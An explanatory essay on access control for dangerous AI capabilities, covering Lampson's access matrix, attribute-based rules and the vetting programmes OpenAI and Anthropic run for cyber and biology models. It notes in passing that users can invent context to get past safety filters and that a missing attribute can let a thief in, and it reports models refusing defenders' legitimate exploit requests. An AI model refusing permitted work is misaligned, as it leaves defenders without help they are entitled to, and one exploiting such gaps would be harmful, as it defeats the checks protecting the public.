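# Access control for dangerous AI capabilities based on purpose and context

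## Access control and dangerous model capabilities

Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine who may do what with a protected resource. Operating systems use it to keep users out of each other's files, hospitals to protect patient records, and armed forces to protect classified documents. AI developers now use it too, because some of their models' capabilities would cause serious harm if misused. For example, a model that finds exploitable flaws in software helps both the people who repair the software and the people who want to break into it. A capability that a developer limits to approved users because of this risk is a *restricted capability*.

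Computer scientists have worked on formal models of access control for more than fifty years, mostly for files and databases. Those models can make access rights depend on facts about the user, the purpose of the use, and duties that continue after access begins. AI developers want similar conditions, but it is less clear that the existing methods can enforce them when they have to protect an AI model's capabilities and requests are written in ordinary prose.

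### The same request from different people

Suppose a caller asks a locksmith to open the front door of a house. The caller may live there and have lost the key, or may be a burglar. The address, the lock and the caller's words are the same in both cases, so the locksmith can't tell which is true by studying the request more closely. A careful locksmith therefore asks for proof that the caller lives there.

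Requests to AI models often have both legitimate and harmful uses. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine researchers need the answer, but it would also help someone alter a virus to evade the immune system. In software security, OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* gives the example of the instruction "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a user who means to defend or to attack.

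A safety filter that uses only the text of a request can't distinguish a researcher from an attacker who sends the same words. Refusing turns away the researcher (an over-refusal, in Wybitul's terms), while answering helps the attacker (an under-refusal). Some filters try to infer the user's situation from the conversation, but users can invent whatever context will get an answer.

Knowledge or technology that serves both legitimate and harmful ends is usually called *dual-use*. Computer security is a clear example because defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques, as OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* acknowledges. A developer therefore cannot simply remove a model's offensive abilities and keep its defensive ones.

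### A hospital security team asks for access

For example, a hospital group's security team might ask a developer for access to its model's restricted ability to find software flaws. The team wants to find flaws in the systems the group runs, such as patient records and appointment booking, and fix them before an attacker finds them.

*Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October 2026 that, according to Google, its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a flaw exposing sensitive data in software that hospitals use worldwide. Two months earlier, the health AI coalition CHAI had set up a work group on the risks such models pose to health organisations. *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the coalition plans playbooks for defending against the models and for using them.

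Most people would want the team to have the ability. They would also want the developer to ask some questions first. A sensible gatekeeper would like to know:

- whether the request really comes from the hospital group, or from somebody using its name
- which people will use the ability, and whether each of them still works on the team
- which systems the group runs, and whether it has the authority to test them (hospitals buy much of their software and rent some of their computers, so running a system and having permission to probe it can come apart)
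- what the team will do when it finds a flaw, including whether it will tell the vendor
- who else will see the results, and how the team will store them
- when the need ends, and who will tell the developer if it ends early.

Developers already collect some information about users' identity and purpose. OpenAI opens dual-use security work to vetted customers and uses its *Request Daybreak Access* form to ask applicants for additional identification and information about their professional use. OpenAI says it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

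### The access matrix

The standard way to record who may do what goes back to *Protection* (Lampson, 1971), which proposed a table as a single abstract description of the many unrelated protection mechanisms in the computers of the day. Each row stands for somebody or something that can ask for access, and each column for a thing that needs protection. The cell where they meet lists the kinds of access allowed, such as "read" or "write".

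Lampson's names for the parts have not all lasted. The one who asks is now the *subject*, the thing asked for is the *object*, and the kind of use is the *right*. A developer's matrix for the hospital group might look like this:

| Subject | General assistance | Flaw-finding ability | Usage records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital security team | use | use | |
| Hospital billing office | use | | |
| Developer's monitoring staff | use | | read |

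To decide a request, the system looks in the cell where the row and column meet. In Lampson's example, when a user tries to read a file, the program that handles files checks the cell for "read" and refuses if the word is missing. The billing office's cell under the flaw-finding ability is empty, so the system refuses its request.

Almost no system stores the table in this form, because most cells are empty. Instead, systems store each object's entries in an access control list, or each subject's entries with that subject. Lampson and later writers call an entry stored with a subject a "capability", which is unrelated to what an AI model can do.

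The matrix also has rules for changing it. In Lampson's scheme, a subject with the "owner" right over an object can add entries to that object's column. Another holder can pass on a right only if its entry carries a copy flag. In the hospital case, the developer owns the flaw-finding column and could give the security team "use" without the flag. The team could not then add an outside contractor to the table, but it could still do the contractor's work and hand over the results. Lampson noticed this kind of gap in 1971. The basic rules do not stop a subject from cooperating with an independent third party, and his example was cheating on a test.

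A cell in the matrix records which rights a subject has, but not why. As Park and Sandhu note in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, a right exists whether or not the subject is using it, and it allows repeated access until somebody explicitly revokes it. Later work filled these gaps. *Attributes*, which are recorded facts about a user, a resource or the setting, let a rule admit anyone who fits a description, so nobody has to enter each user in the table beforehand. *Purposes* make the right depend on what the use is for, so the security team could have it for testing the group's own systems but not for anything else. *Continuing duties*, the concern of usage control, require the user to keep meeting certain terms during and after use, and let the system withdraw the right when the user stops meeting them.

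### One request, step by step

An access control system has to evaluate the matrix, or whatever rules replace it, and then act on the result. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates these two jobs. The *decision point* evaluates the rules, and the *enforcement point* carries out the decision. The two can run on different machines, and one decision point can serve many enforcement points.

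For the hospital team, a single request would go like this:

1. An engineer signs in and asks the model to examine the appointment-booking system for flaws. The request reaches the enforcement point, a piece of software that stands between users and the model.
2. The enforcement point holds the request and sends a query to the decision point. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, a published standard for these messages, give the query four parts: the subject, the action (the right), the resource (the object) and the context, such as the time of day or the location.
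3. The decision point evaluates the rules that apply, using the facts in the query and any others it can look up, for instance whether the engineer's approval is still current.
4. It replies "true" or "false". The reply can also carry extra information, such as a reason for refusing or an instruction to make the user sign in by a stronger method.
5. On "true" the enforcement point passes the request to the model. On "false" it must not.

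For safety, the standard by Gazitt and colleagues treats an error while evaluating a request as a refusal. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (Legg and Dangerville, 2026), a draft standard for writing access rules, extends this caution to obligations, which are actions required for access to go ahead. For example, if the decision point allows access provided that the hospital's head of security is notified, the enforcement point must refuse if it has no means of sending the notice.

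A weakness of this division of labour is that many decision points keep no records of their own and rely on the enforcement point for the relevant facts. If the enforcement point describes a request wrongly, the decision point will apply its rules correctly to the wrong request. This seldom matters with files, because a file has a name. But a request to a language model has no label naming the capability it draws on, so somebody has to work that out from the text.

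### Why the developer has to run the model

An enforcement point is useful only if requests must pass through it. A company can arrange this for files on its own server, but it is much harder for something people can copy and use elsewhere.

A trained model is both information, stored in a file that anyone who holds it can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that can write an essay or sort social media posts. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) bases its account of AI deployment on this difference. *Structured access* means letting people use the tool through a controlled service that allows only certain uses, without giving them the file.

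Shevlane thinks publishing only part of the file would not work, because any amount of practical know-how that is enough for its good applications is also enough for its bad ones. Microsoft researchers tried something similar with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the model fully, while the rest could not get any text from it.

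Shevlane divides the controls in structured access into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building their own version. This second group matters because AI is also dual-use in the sense that people can take a system its makers designed only for good ends and adapt it to bad ones.

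Both kinds of control work far better when the developer keeps the model on its own computers. The developer can then make users log in, monitor their queries, cap the number of queries, block people who break the rules, and change the rules later. OpenAI did much of this with GPT-3, an early language model. It treated some uses as generally safe, such as pulling keywords out of a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. If the model runs on a user's own computer, the developer can require a licence key or encrypt the model's weights, but Shevlane calls this "an uphill struggle". The user controls the computer that enforces these restrictions, and the developer cannot watch what the user does.

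So any rule for the hospital team works only if the model is hosted, and it protects the public only to the extent that attackers can't get the same capability elsewhere. That is a serious limit. When OpenAI launched its trusted-access pilot, it said it expected many models with strong security capabilities to become widely available soon, including open-weight models, which anyone can download.

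Structured access also gives a good deal of power to the developer, who has a commercial interest in who gets access. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that publishing the model would let each user use it but give them no say over how others do. Both points seem right to me, but they describe only what could happen.

### Expression and enforcement

A rule for the hospital team can fail in two ways. It may not match what the gatekeeper wants, which is a problem of *expression*. Even if it does, the system may be unable to determine whether a request complies, which is a problem of *enforcement*.

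Policies are hard to express as rules because people write them in ordinary language. A colleague would understand "only for defensive work on systems the group runs", but it must be written as a test on recorded facts before a decision point can apply it. Hu and colleagues warn that such statements may be ambiguous and hard to encode. They say that the rules people can write depend on the rule language and on how rich the available attributes are. If nobody keeps a list of the systems the hospital group runs, no rule can refer to it.

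Legg and Dangerville give an example of a rule that leaves somebody out. A patient asks to read his own medical record, but the only rule in force admits people with an e-mail address at the medical company. His address is elsewhere, so no rule applies, and an enforcement point that denies access in such cases will refuse him even though every component has worked as designed. Their next example fixes this by adding a rule that lets patients read their own records.

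A rule that the purpose of the request must be "repairing the group's own systems" takes one line to write, since it only compares the purpose claimed with the purpose allowed. Better drafting will not make the rule enforceable, because the person making the request also supplies the claim. Lampson's 1971 paper describes an idealised system in which programs communicate only by messages, and the system stamps each message with the sender's number. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The sender chooses the last three numbers but cannot affect the first. In the hospital case, a secure sign-in supplies something like that first number, while a purpose that the engineer types into a box is like the other three, because the engineer chooses it.

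Wybitul proposes relying on facts that are hard to fake, such as identity checks, institutional affiliations and official certificates. How much a developer can check also depends on how a request reaches it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI may limit its more permissive models where it can see less about the user, the environment or the purpose, as when customers reach the models through another company's platform. These checks can establish that the engineer works for the hospital group, but they are much weaker evidence of why the engineer is asking. A real employee with a valid certificate could still use the capability against somebody else's system.

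## What AI developers' restricted-access programmes require

OpenAI and Anthropic both run *restricted-access programmes*, which give approved users access to restricted capabilities, and both publish much of what they require of applicants. The terms changed several times during 2026 as new models came out. This section describes the terms as of late 2026, except where an earlier date is given.

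### OpenAI's programme for security work

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It did so because restrictions on ambiguous requests had got in the way of good-faith security work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Teams that needed more permissive models could ask for an invitation. By June OpenAI had three levels: its ordinary model, the same model with adjusted safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for penetration testing and red teaming, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission.

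In August OpenAI regrouped these levels into two tiers of Daybreak, its line of security products. Daybreak Blue covers most defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red covers advanced vulnerability research and authorised attacks.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out advanced requests such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model itself still refuses most of these requests, so OpenAI trained another model that refuses less. In terms of the access matrix, Red users of GPT-5.6-Cyber got access to a different object rather than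 an extra right over the same one.

Adults can apply for Blue as individuals. Only organisations can apply for Red, although OpenAI says some individuals may have it as an exception. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security expertise, the work they have in mind and the account they will use. Individuals must also pass a government ID check and a "know your customer" check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September 2026, individuals have also had to sign in with a hardware security key, and those who don't go back to ordinary access. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised model, requires separate approval in addition to Red.

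Approved users may work only on systems, networks, accounts or data that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. They may not offer Daybreak access to customers or build it into a product. OpenAI's contract terms in August also limited access to staff with "a valid need". Armed forces have a similar rule, *need-to-know*, under which a person must both have clearance and need the information for their task.

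Approval takes effect only when an administrator switches Daybreak on for particular users or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, the user must also switch it on for each request, because it is off by default. An engineer with full approval therefore still gets the ordinary refusals most of the time, which seems a sensible precaution against using the extra permissions by accident.

OpenAI discloses less about what happens after it approves a customer. It lists monitoring among its controls, but its Daybreak help pages and contract terms don't specify what it records or for how long. Customers who want OpenAI to keep none of their data need a separate arrangement. All customers must report any material change to the facts in their application and notify OpenAI immediately if they suspect misuse. OpenAI gives no expiry date for approvals, but it can suspend or end access at its sole discretion,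 without a refund.

A refused applicant has little recourse. In August OpenAI allowed neither retries nor appeals after a failed verification, and its support staff could not overturn or explain the result. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI also removed Blue from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and invited people to apply again, but did not promise approval.

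### OpenAI's programmes for biology

OpenAI has several overlapping schemes for biology. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes one for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Institutions request an application from their account representative, and OpenAI considers their intended use and their biosafety and security controls. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks output associated with weapons. OpenAI promises close monitoring, but does not disclose how long access lasts or whether a refused institution can appeal.

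OpenAI's application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. A reviewer can compare the claimed purpose with that mission, and could at least ask why a crop-breeding institute wanted help with human respiratory viruses. The customer may then use the models only for the activities in its approved application. The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders, and a named person who oversees access. Customers must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of suspected misuse.

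GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of models for life sciences research, depends much more on vetting. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, but still to refuse malicious requests that would help someone build a weapon. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) names trusted access as the primary safeguard. No automated monitor blocks unsafe answers as the model produces them. If OpenAI approves the wrong organisation, the remaining protections are the model's refusals and whatever reviewers notice later.

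Before approving a customer, OpenAI looks at its mission, proposed use, governance and ability to control who uses the model. Businesses also go through verification and compliance screening. After approval, OpenAI checks for misuse using automated classifiers (programs that sort text by content), account-level indicators, information from the customer and, in some cases, specialist review. Activity that does not fit the approved purpose or a material change in who the users are can trigger a review. OpenAI may then ask questions, narrow the access or revoke it.

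OpenAI's life sciences programme now also has two tiers. Rosalind Research is for frontier biology, and Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work such as reading papers and planning experiments. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, Discovery has the stricter monitoring. Research users can do more, but OpenAI may be relying on closer vetting of them instead.

Organisations with business agreements can apply for either tier, and laboratories at US universities have a separate route. Both tiers cover internal work only. OpenAI also sponsors access for trusted developers of pandemic defences, as it announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. According to its *Request access* form, OpenAI may later give access to applicants it cannot admit now. It directs applicants with questions about a decision to the instructions in their notice, and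 does not set out a public appeal procedure or an end date for approvals.

### Anthropic's Glasswing, Fable and Mythos

Anthropic began with a smaller group, giving a preview of its Mythos model through Project Glasswing to organisations whose software many people depend on. It later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* lists power, water and telecom companies and healthcare providers among the additions. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to pass a security review. Anthropic chose partners mainly by how much harm an attack on them would cause, which is an unusual basis for granting access.

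In June 2026 Anthropic announced a public version, Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that it blocked some high-risk security and biology requests and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a user's standing determines how much of the model they can reach. On one benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

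Security teams now apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which also adjusts the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. It has three tiers:

| Tier | Work covered | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
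| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

The evidence required rises with the tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks individuals for a photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. An in-house red team must also:

- prove that its organisation has a security programme, for example with a current certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year
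- name its lead and give its approximate size
- confirm that somebody with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance
- show professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report.

Anthropic asks for links to sources it can check independently, such as public registries, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. But some requirements are statements by the applicant organisation, which attests that it runs background checks and controls its devices, and confirms that its tests are authorised.

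The hospital team from the earlier example would probably belong in Defense Access, which Anthropic recommends for most operators of critical infrastructure. The team could then work on the hospital group's own code, products and infrastructure. If the hospital relied on outside testers, their firm would have to apply separately. A firm that works for clients also needs approval for each service, under which clients receive finished reports but not the model's raw output. In principle, these rules close the gap Lampson noticed, though the hospital's engineers could still send a contractor the results.

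Some requests remain off limits in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion and anything with a stated malicious intent, though attackers can avoid that last restriction by not stating their intent. Anthropic requires members to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, and by default people review what its automated systems flag. The default retention period for Mythos is 30 days. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic plans a system that would leave the records in cloud storage the customer controls.

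Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit on users in the upper two tiers, all its workspaces automatically lose access until the number comes down. Anthropic does not state an expiry date for approvals.

Refused applicants keep any lower tier they qualify for and can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. This is more generous than OpenAI's rule in August, but it does not provide an appeal to somebody else. An honest applicant may fail both times. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusal that include an organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence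 or law enforcement customers.

For biology, Anthropic directs researchers to a Life Sciences Verification Program. Its Mythos page does not disclose the criteria.

### The US government's part

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after Anthropic announced Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Both became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

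The terms of Mythos 5's return support that reading. Anthropic announced that it had restored access for "a set of US organizations" after the government approved. So the government affected who could use the model as well as whether Anthropic could offer it.

The US government still takes part in individual decisions. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the government, and does not disclose which of them makes the final decision. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier without new approval for current models. In August, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic was expanding Glasswing alongside government partners, with a focus on critical infrastructure.

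The developer controls the model's column in the access matrix, but a government can revoke every permission in it overnight. A hospital that has kept all its commitments could lose access because of a dispute about the model, so a realistic access rule has to allow for conditions unrelated to the user.

### Do the limits put defenders at a disadvantage?

People in security object that limits fall hardest on those who obey them, because attackers do not have to fill in application forms. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

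Defenders often write a working exploit for a published flaw to find out whether their own systems are vulnerable. In an example OpenAI published in May, a user asked the default GPT-5.5 for an exploit for a flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. The model either flagged the chat or declined and offered a scanner for affected versions. The scanner is useful, but it can't show whether the attack would succeed against a particular system.

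Even approved specialists complained of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said its successor took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI published this as a customer's endorsement, so it deserves some caution, but it suggests what a defender without access might be missing.

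The requirements are also harder for small applicants to meet. An independent researcher cannot apply for the upper tiers at either company. A small testing firm with no industry accreditation can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it has a year-old registration, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Large firms usually have these already. Axios observed in June that AI companies now help to decide which of several competing defenders get the most advanced tools.

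The argument for limits starts from the same facts. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find over 400 flaws in a popular operating system kernel that could let an attacker gain extra privileges. The kernel's maintainers have to fix all of them because an attacker may need only one. If OpenAI had released the model to everyone on the day it finished training, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws before anybody had a patch. Filters can't yet solve the problem alone. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic explained that it was holding Mythos back because no developer, as far as it knew, had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse.

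This seems a good reason to have some limit, but it does not justify slow or unexplained decisions. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches without getting direct access to the model. A hospital could use this to fix flaws in its own code without gaining a general tool for finding flaws in other people's.

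### How long a limit stays useful

The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones. Once they match a restricted model, the restriction still inconveniences honest users but does little to stop others, who can use the open-weight models instead.

Restricting a capability gives defenders time to prepare before attackers get it. The restriction's value depends on how defenders use that time, and slow vetting leaves them less of it. Suppose open-weight models catch up after eight months, and a hospital needs three months to find and fix its worst security flaws. If approving the hospital takes two weeks, it finishes about four and a half months before attackers get the same tool. If approval takes five months, it finishes just as attackers get the tool, and the restriction has achieved almost nothing for that hospital.

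Defensive work in computer security can remain useful after the access restriction ends, because a flaw stays fixed once everyone has installed the patch. In biology, researchers may need years to turn early access into a vaccine, and knowledge of how to alter a virus stays dangerous even if they had it first. A few months' lead is therefore probably worth less in biology, but losing it could do more harm.

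The restriction also has to change as models improve. OpenAI's current rules seem to fit this pattern. Blue access is enough to reduce refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra require Red access. OpenAI doesn't give the open-weight lag as its reason. An access rule that names a particular model will need frequent rewriting.

### What the programmes have in common

The programmes have largely the same requirements, though their names and tiers differ. The list below marks the requirements that come from only one company's published terms.

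1. **Identity.** The person who applies proves who they are, often with a government ID.
2. **Organisation.** The applicant shows that the organisation exists and that they may act for it. Individuals can apply without one only for the lower security tiers.
3. **Legitimate work.** The applicant shows that its work calls for the capability, through its mission, qualifications or record.
4. **Scope.** Approval covers particular models and kinds of work, and riskier ones need stronger evidence.
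5. **Permitted use.** Users may use the capability only for approved purposes, such as defending systems or carrying out the research in the application.
6. **Authorised targets.** In security work, the user owns or operates the system or has permission to test it.
7. **Individual need.** The organisation gives access only to staff whose tasks require it.
8. **No passing on.** Users keep the access inside the organisation unless the developer separately approves work for customers.
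9. **Secure accounts.** Users protect their accounts, and in the higher tiers their devices, against theft and insiders.
10. **Monitoring.** The developer watches for misuse after approval, usually with some retained data, and may ask people to review suspicious activity.
11. **Reporting.** The customer tells the developer about suspected misuse and about changes to the facts in its application. OpenAI writes both duties into its contracts.
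12. **Outside conditions.** Access can depend on export controls, the law where the user works or, for Anthropic's highest tier, a review with the US government.
13. **Revocation.** The developer can narrow, suspend or withdraw access, largely at its own discretion.
14. **Expiry.** Access ends when the need for it does. OpenAI requires GPT-Rosalind customers to remove users who no longer have a legitimate need, but neither company publishes a fixed end date for an organisation's approval.

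## Rules based on attributes of the user, the capability and the setting

Most of these requirements concern facts that an access matrix cannot record, such as who the applicant is, which systems the hospital may test and when its approval runs out. *Attribute-based access control* (ABAC) bases the decision directly on such facts. Hu and colleagues define it as a method that grants or denies requests by testing attributes of the subject and object, and conditions in the environment, against a set of policies.

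Formally, an ABAC rule is a Boolean function, meaning one whose value is either true or false. Its inputs are attributes of the user (u), the resource (r), the action (a) and the environment (e). For example:

    allow(u, r, a, e) =
        u.team = "hospital security"
        AND r.capability = "flaw-finding"
        AND a = "use"
        AND e.date < 1 April 2027

All four tests must succeed. The rule assumes that some other component has already worked out which capability the request draws on.

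Because the rule doesn't list individual engineers, a new team member gets access as soon as the hospital records which team they are on. This is convenient, but it is also risky when the capability is dangerous. A developer can limit the risk by making its own approval of each user one of the attributes the rule checks.

### Roles and attributes

Many organisations use *role-based access control* instead. An administrator gives each person a role, such as nurse or manager, and each role has a fixed set of rights. Roles and names on an access list are both attributes, so Hu and colleagues treat these two older methods as special cases of ABAC.

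Roles work well when a person's job alone determines their access. They become awkward when a decision depends on several facts, such as the user's location and whether they have had recent privacy training, because the administrator then needs a separate role for each combination. This problem is known as "role explosion". Three tiers of work, four hospitals and a training requirement that is either met or unmet would make 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 roles, while attribute-based access control (ABAC) would need three attributes.

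The older methods do make it easier to find out who has access. With an access list, the developer reads the list. Hu and colleagues warn that with ABAC the owner may have to simulate a request from every known user. That could be a heavy burden for a large government department, but it is probably manageable for a programme that admits a few dozen people from each organisation. A regulator might reasonably want to know who has access.

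### The hospital team's policy

The standards body OASIS maintains XACML, a well-known language for writing attribute rules. Version 3.0 tied the rules to XML, a text format that marks up data with tags. In February 2026, OASIS published drafts that separate the rules from XML. ACAL, the draft language by Legg and Dangerville, is now the underlying model, and OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) defines how to write it in XML.

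An ACAL rule has a condition and an effect, which is either "permit" or "deny". If the condition is true, the rule produces its effect. If it is false, the rule does not apply. A simple policy for the hospital team might have four rules:

1. Stolen accounts: deny the request if the user's account status is "stolen".
2. Examination: permit the user to examine a system for flaws if they belong to the hospital's security team, their approval has not expired, and the system is on the hospital group's register of systems it may test.
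3. Exploits: permit the user to write a working exploit if they meet all the conditions of the examination rule and also hold a current penetration-testing certificate.
4. Everything else: deny.

The decision point takes the rules in order and uses the first one that applies. (ACAL offers other ways to combine rules, which matter when rules conflict.)

Suppose an engineer on the team asks the model to examine the appointment-booking system. Nobody has reported the engineer's account stolen, so the stolen-accounts rule does not apply. The engineer's approval runs until March and the booking system is on the register, so the examination rule permits the request.

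The engineer then asks the model to examine a server owned by the company that handles the hospital's billing. That server is not on the register, so the examination rule does not apply. The exploit rule does not apply either, and the last rule denies the request. The engineer may have had a good reason, but the policy cannot take it into account.

### When an attribute is missing

If the engineer asks for a working exploit while the certification body's website is down, the decision point can't find out whether the engineer holds a certificate. Legg and Dangerville let whoever writes the rule choose what happens in that case.

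By default, a missing attribute counts as an empty collection of values. Nothing in it matches "current certificate", so the exploit rule does not apply and the last rule denies the request. The policy author can instead mark the attribute as required. The result is then "indeterminate", and the reply can name the missing attribute so that the enforcement point can look for it and try again. A cautious enforcement point refuses the request in both cases, but the hospital can learn what to fix only if the attribute was marked as required.

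The default is much more dangerous in the stolen-accounts rule. If the service that records stolen accounts is down, the account status is empty and does not match "stolen", so the rule does not apply. The decision point then moves on to the examination rule, and a thief with the engineer's password gets in.

Legg and Dangerville give the similar example of a policy that admits everyone except credit risks. Anyone whose credit record is unavailable gets access, and some systems let people hide their own records through privacy settings. Legg and Dangerville advise policy writers to avoid such negative rules where possible. The hospital's policy could instead require a recent confirmation that the account is secure. The system would then refuse access if the confirmation were missing, although a fault in the confirmation service would lock out the whole team.

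### Who vouches for an attribute

The decision point can apply the rules correctly and still admit the wrong person if an attribute is false. Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2019) observe in *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* that a wrong value has the same result whether it comes from complacency, error, delay or malice.

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) uses facts from different organizations. The hospital's personnel office knows who works there, a certification body knows who passed its examination, and the developer knows whom it has approved. ABAC therefore needs all of them to be reliable, whereas an access list needs only its owner to be. Users should not control the attributes that give them access. In a military system, for instance, only the security office should be able to set a person's clearance.

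The 2019 guide by Hu and colleagues gives examples of three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Typical source |
|---|---|
| Low | The user's own statement, or a public source run by a third party |
| Medium | A value that somebody has checked, or an authenticated source |
| High | The original source, strong proof of identity, or an authenticated source with a service agreement |

A system can store the level alongside the attribute, and a rule can test it. A self-reported clearance might be enough for access to public information but not to a sensitive system.

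ACAL also lets a rule specify who must have issued an attribute value. If the rule omits the issuer, a value from any issuer will match. A rule that requires only the role "security engineer" could therefore match a value issued by the hospital or by the applicant.

The evidence used in restricted-access programmes varies in strength. A government ID check gives fairly strong evidence of a person's name. A hospital's confirmation that somebody with authority has approved its tests is weaker evidence, because the hospital is reporting on itself, but it matters more to the owner of the target system than the tester's name does.

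An organization may disagree with an attribute even when it comes from a reliable issuer. Hu and colleagues give the example of a lender that is certain which agency issued a credit score but still disagrees with the score.

### A framework for biological tools

Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation. The framework sets out detailed eligibility criteria for access to AI tools trained on biological data, such as models that predict the shape of a protein. Carter and Butchello drew on interviews with developers, funders and other experts, and discussed a draft at a workshop in September 2025.

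Carter and Butchello sort tools into four risk levels and set conditions for each. The conditions also depend on whether users download the full model or reach it through a hosted service:

| Risk level | Example | Who may download it | Who may use it as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Covers sequences from many forms of life, but nobody has validated it in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
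| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that escape existing immunity | Such users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on how variants behave | Such users with a specific project that needs the tool | Such users with a reason for access |

Hosting lowers the requirements by one step because the host keeps control of the model, as with structured access generally. Carter and Butchello would forbid further sharing of downloaded tools at the two higher levels, by licence and perhaps by technical means.

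To assign a tool a risk level, a developer considers how far someone could misuse it, for example to design a more harmful toxin or help a pathogen evade detection. The level can rise if the tool was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or is useful across a wide range of organisms. Ideally, biosecurity experts would help with the assessment, but many developers don't have access to any.

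The checks on users build up in the same way:

- For an identifiable, legitimate user, the developer checks an e-mail address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. An institutional e-mail address, membership of a group or a reasonable explanation can show the link.
- For a user with a reason for access, the developer also makes a phone or video call or checks a government ID. It looks for signs that the user belongs to the scientific community, such as publications, conference appearances or an employer with a relevant mission. The user also completes training on preventing misuse, if any exists.
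- For a user with a specific project, the developer also verifies the project plans. It can ask for grant documents or evidence of institutional oversight, or contact a colleague who knows the work.

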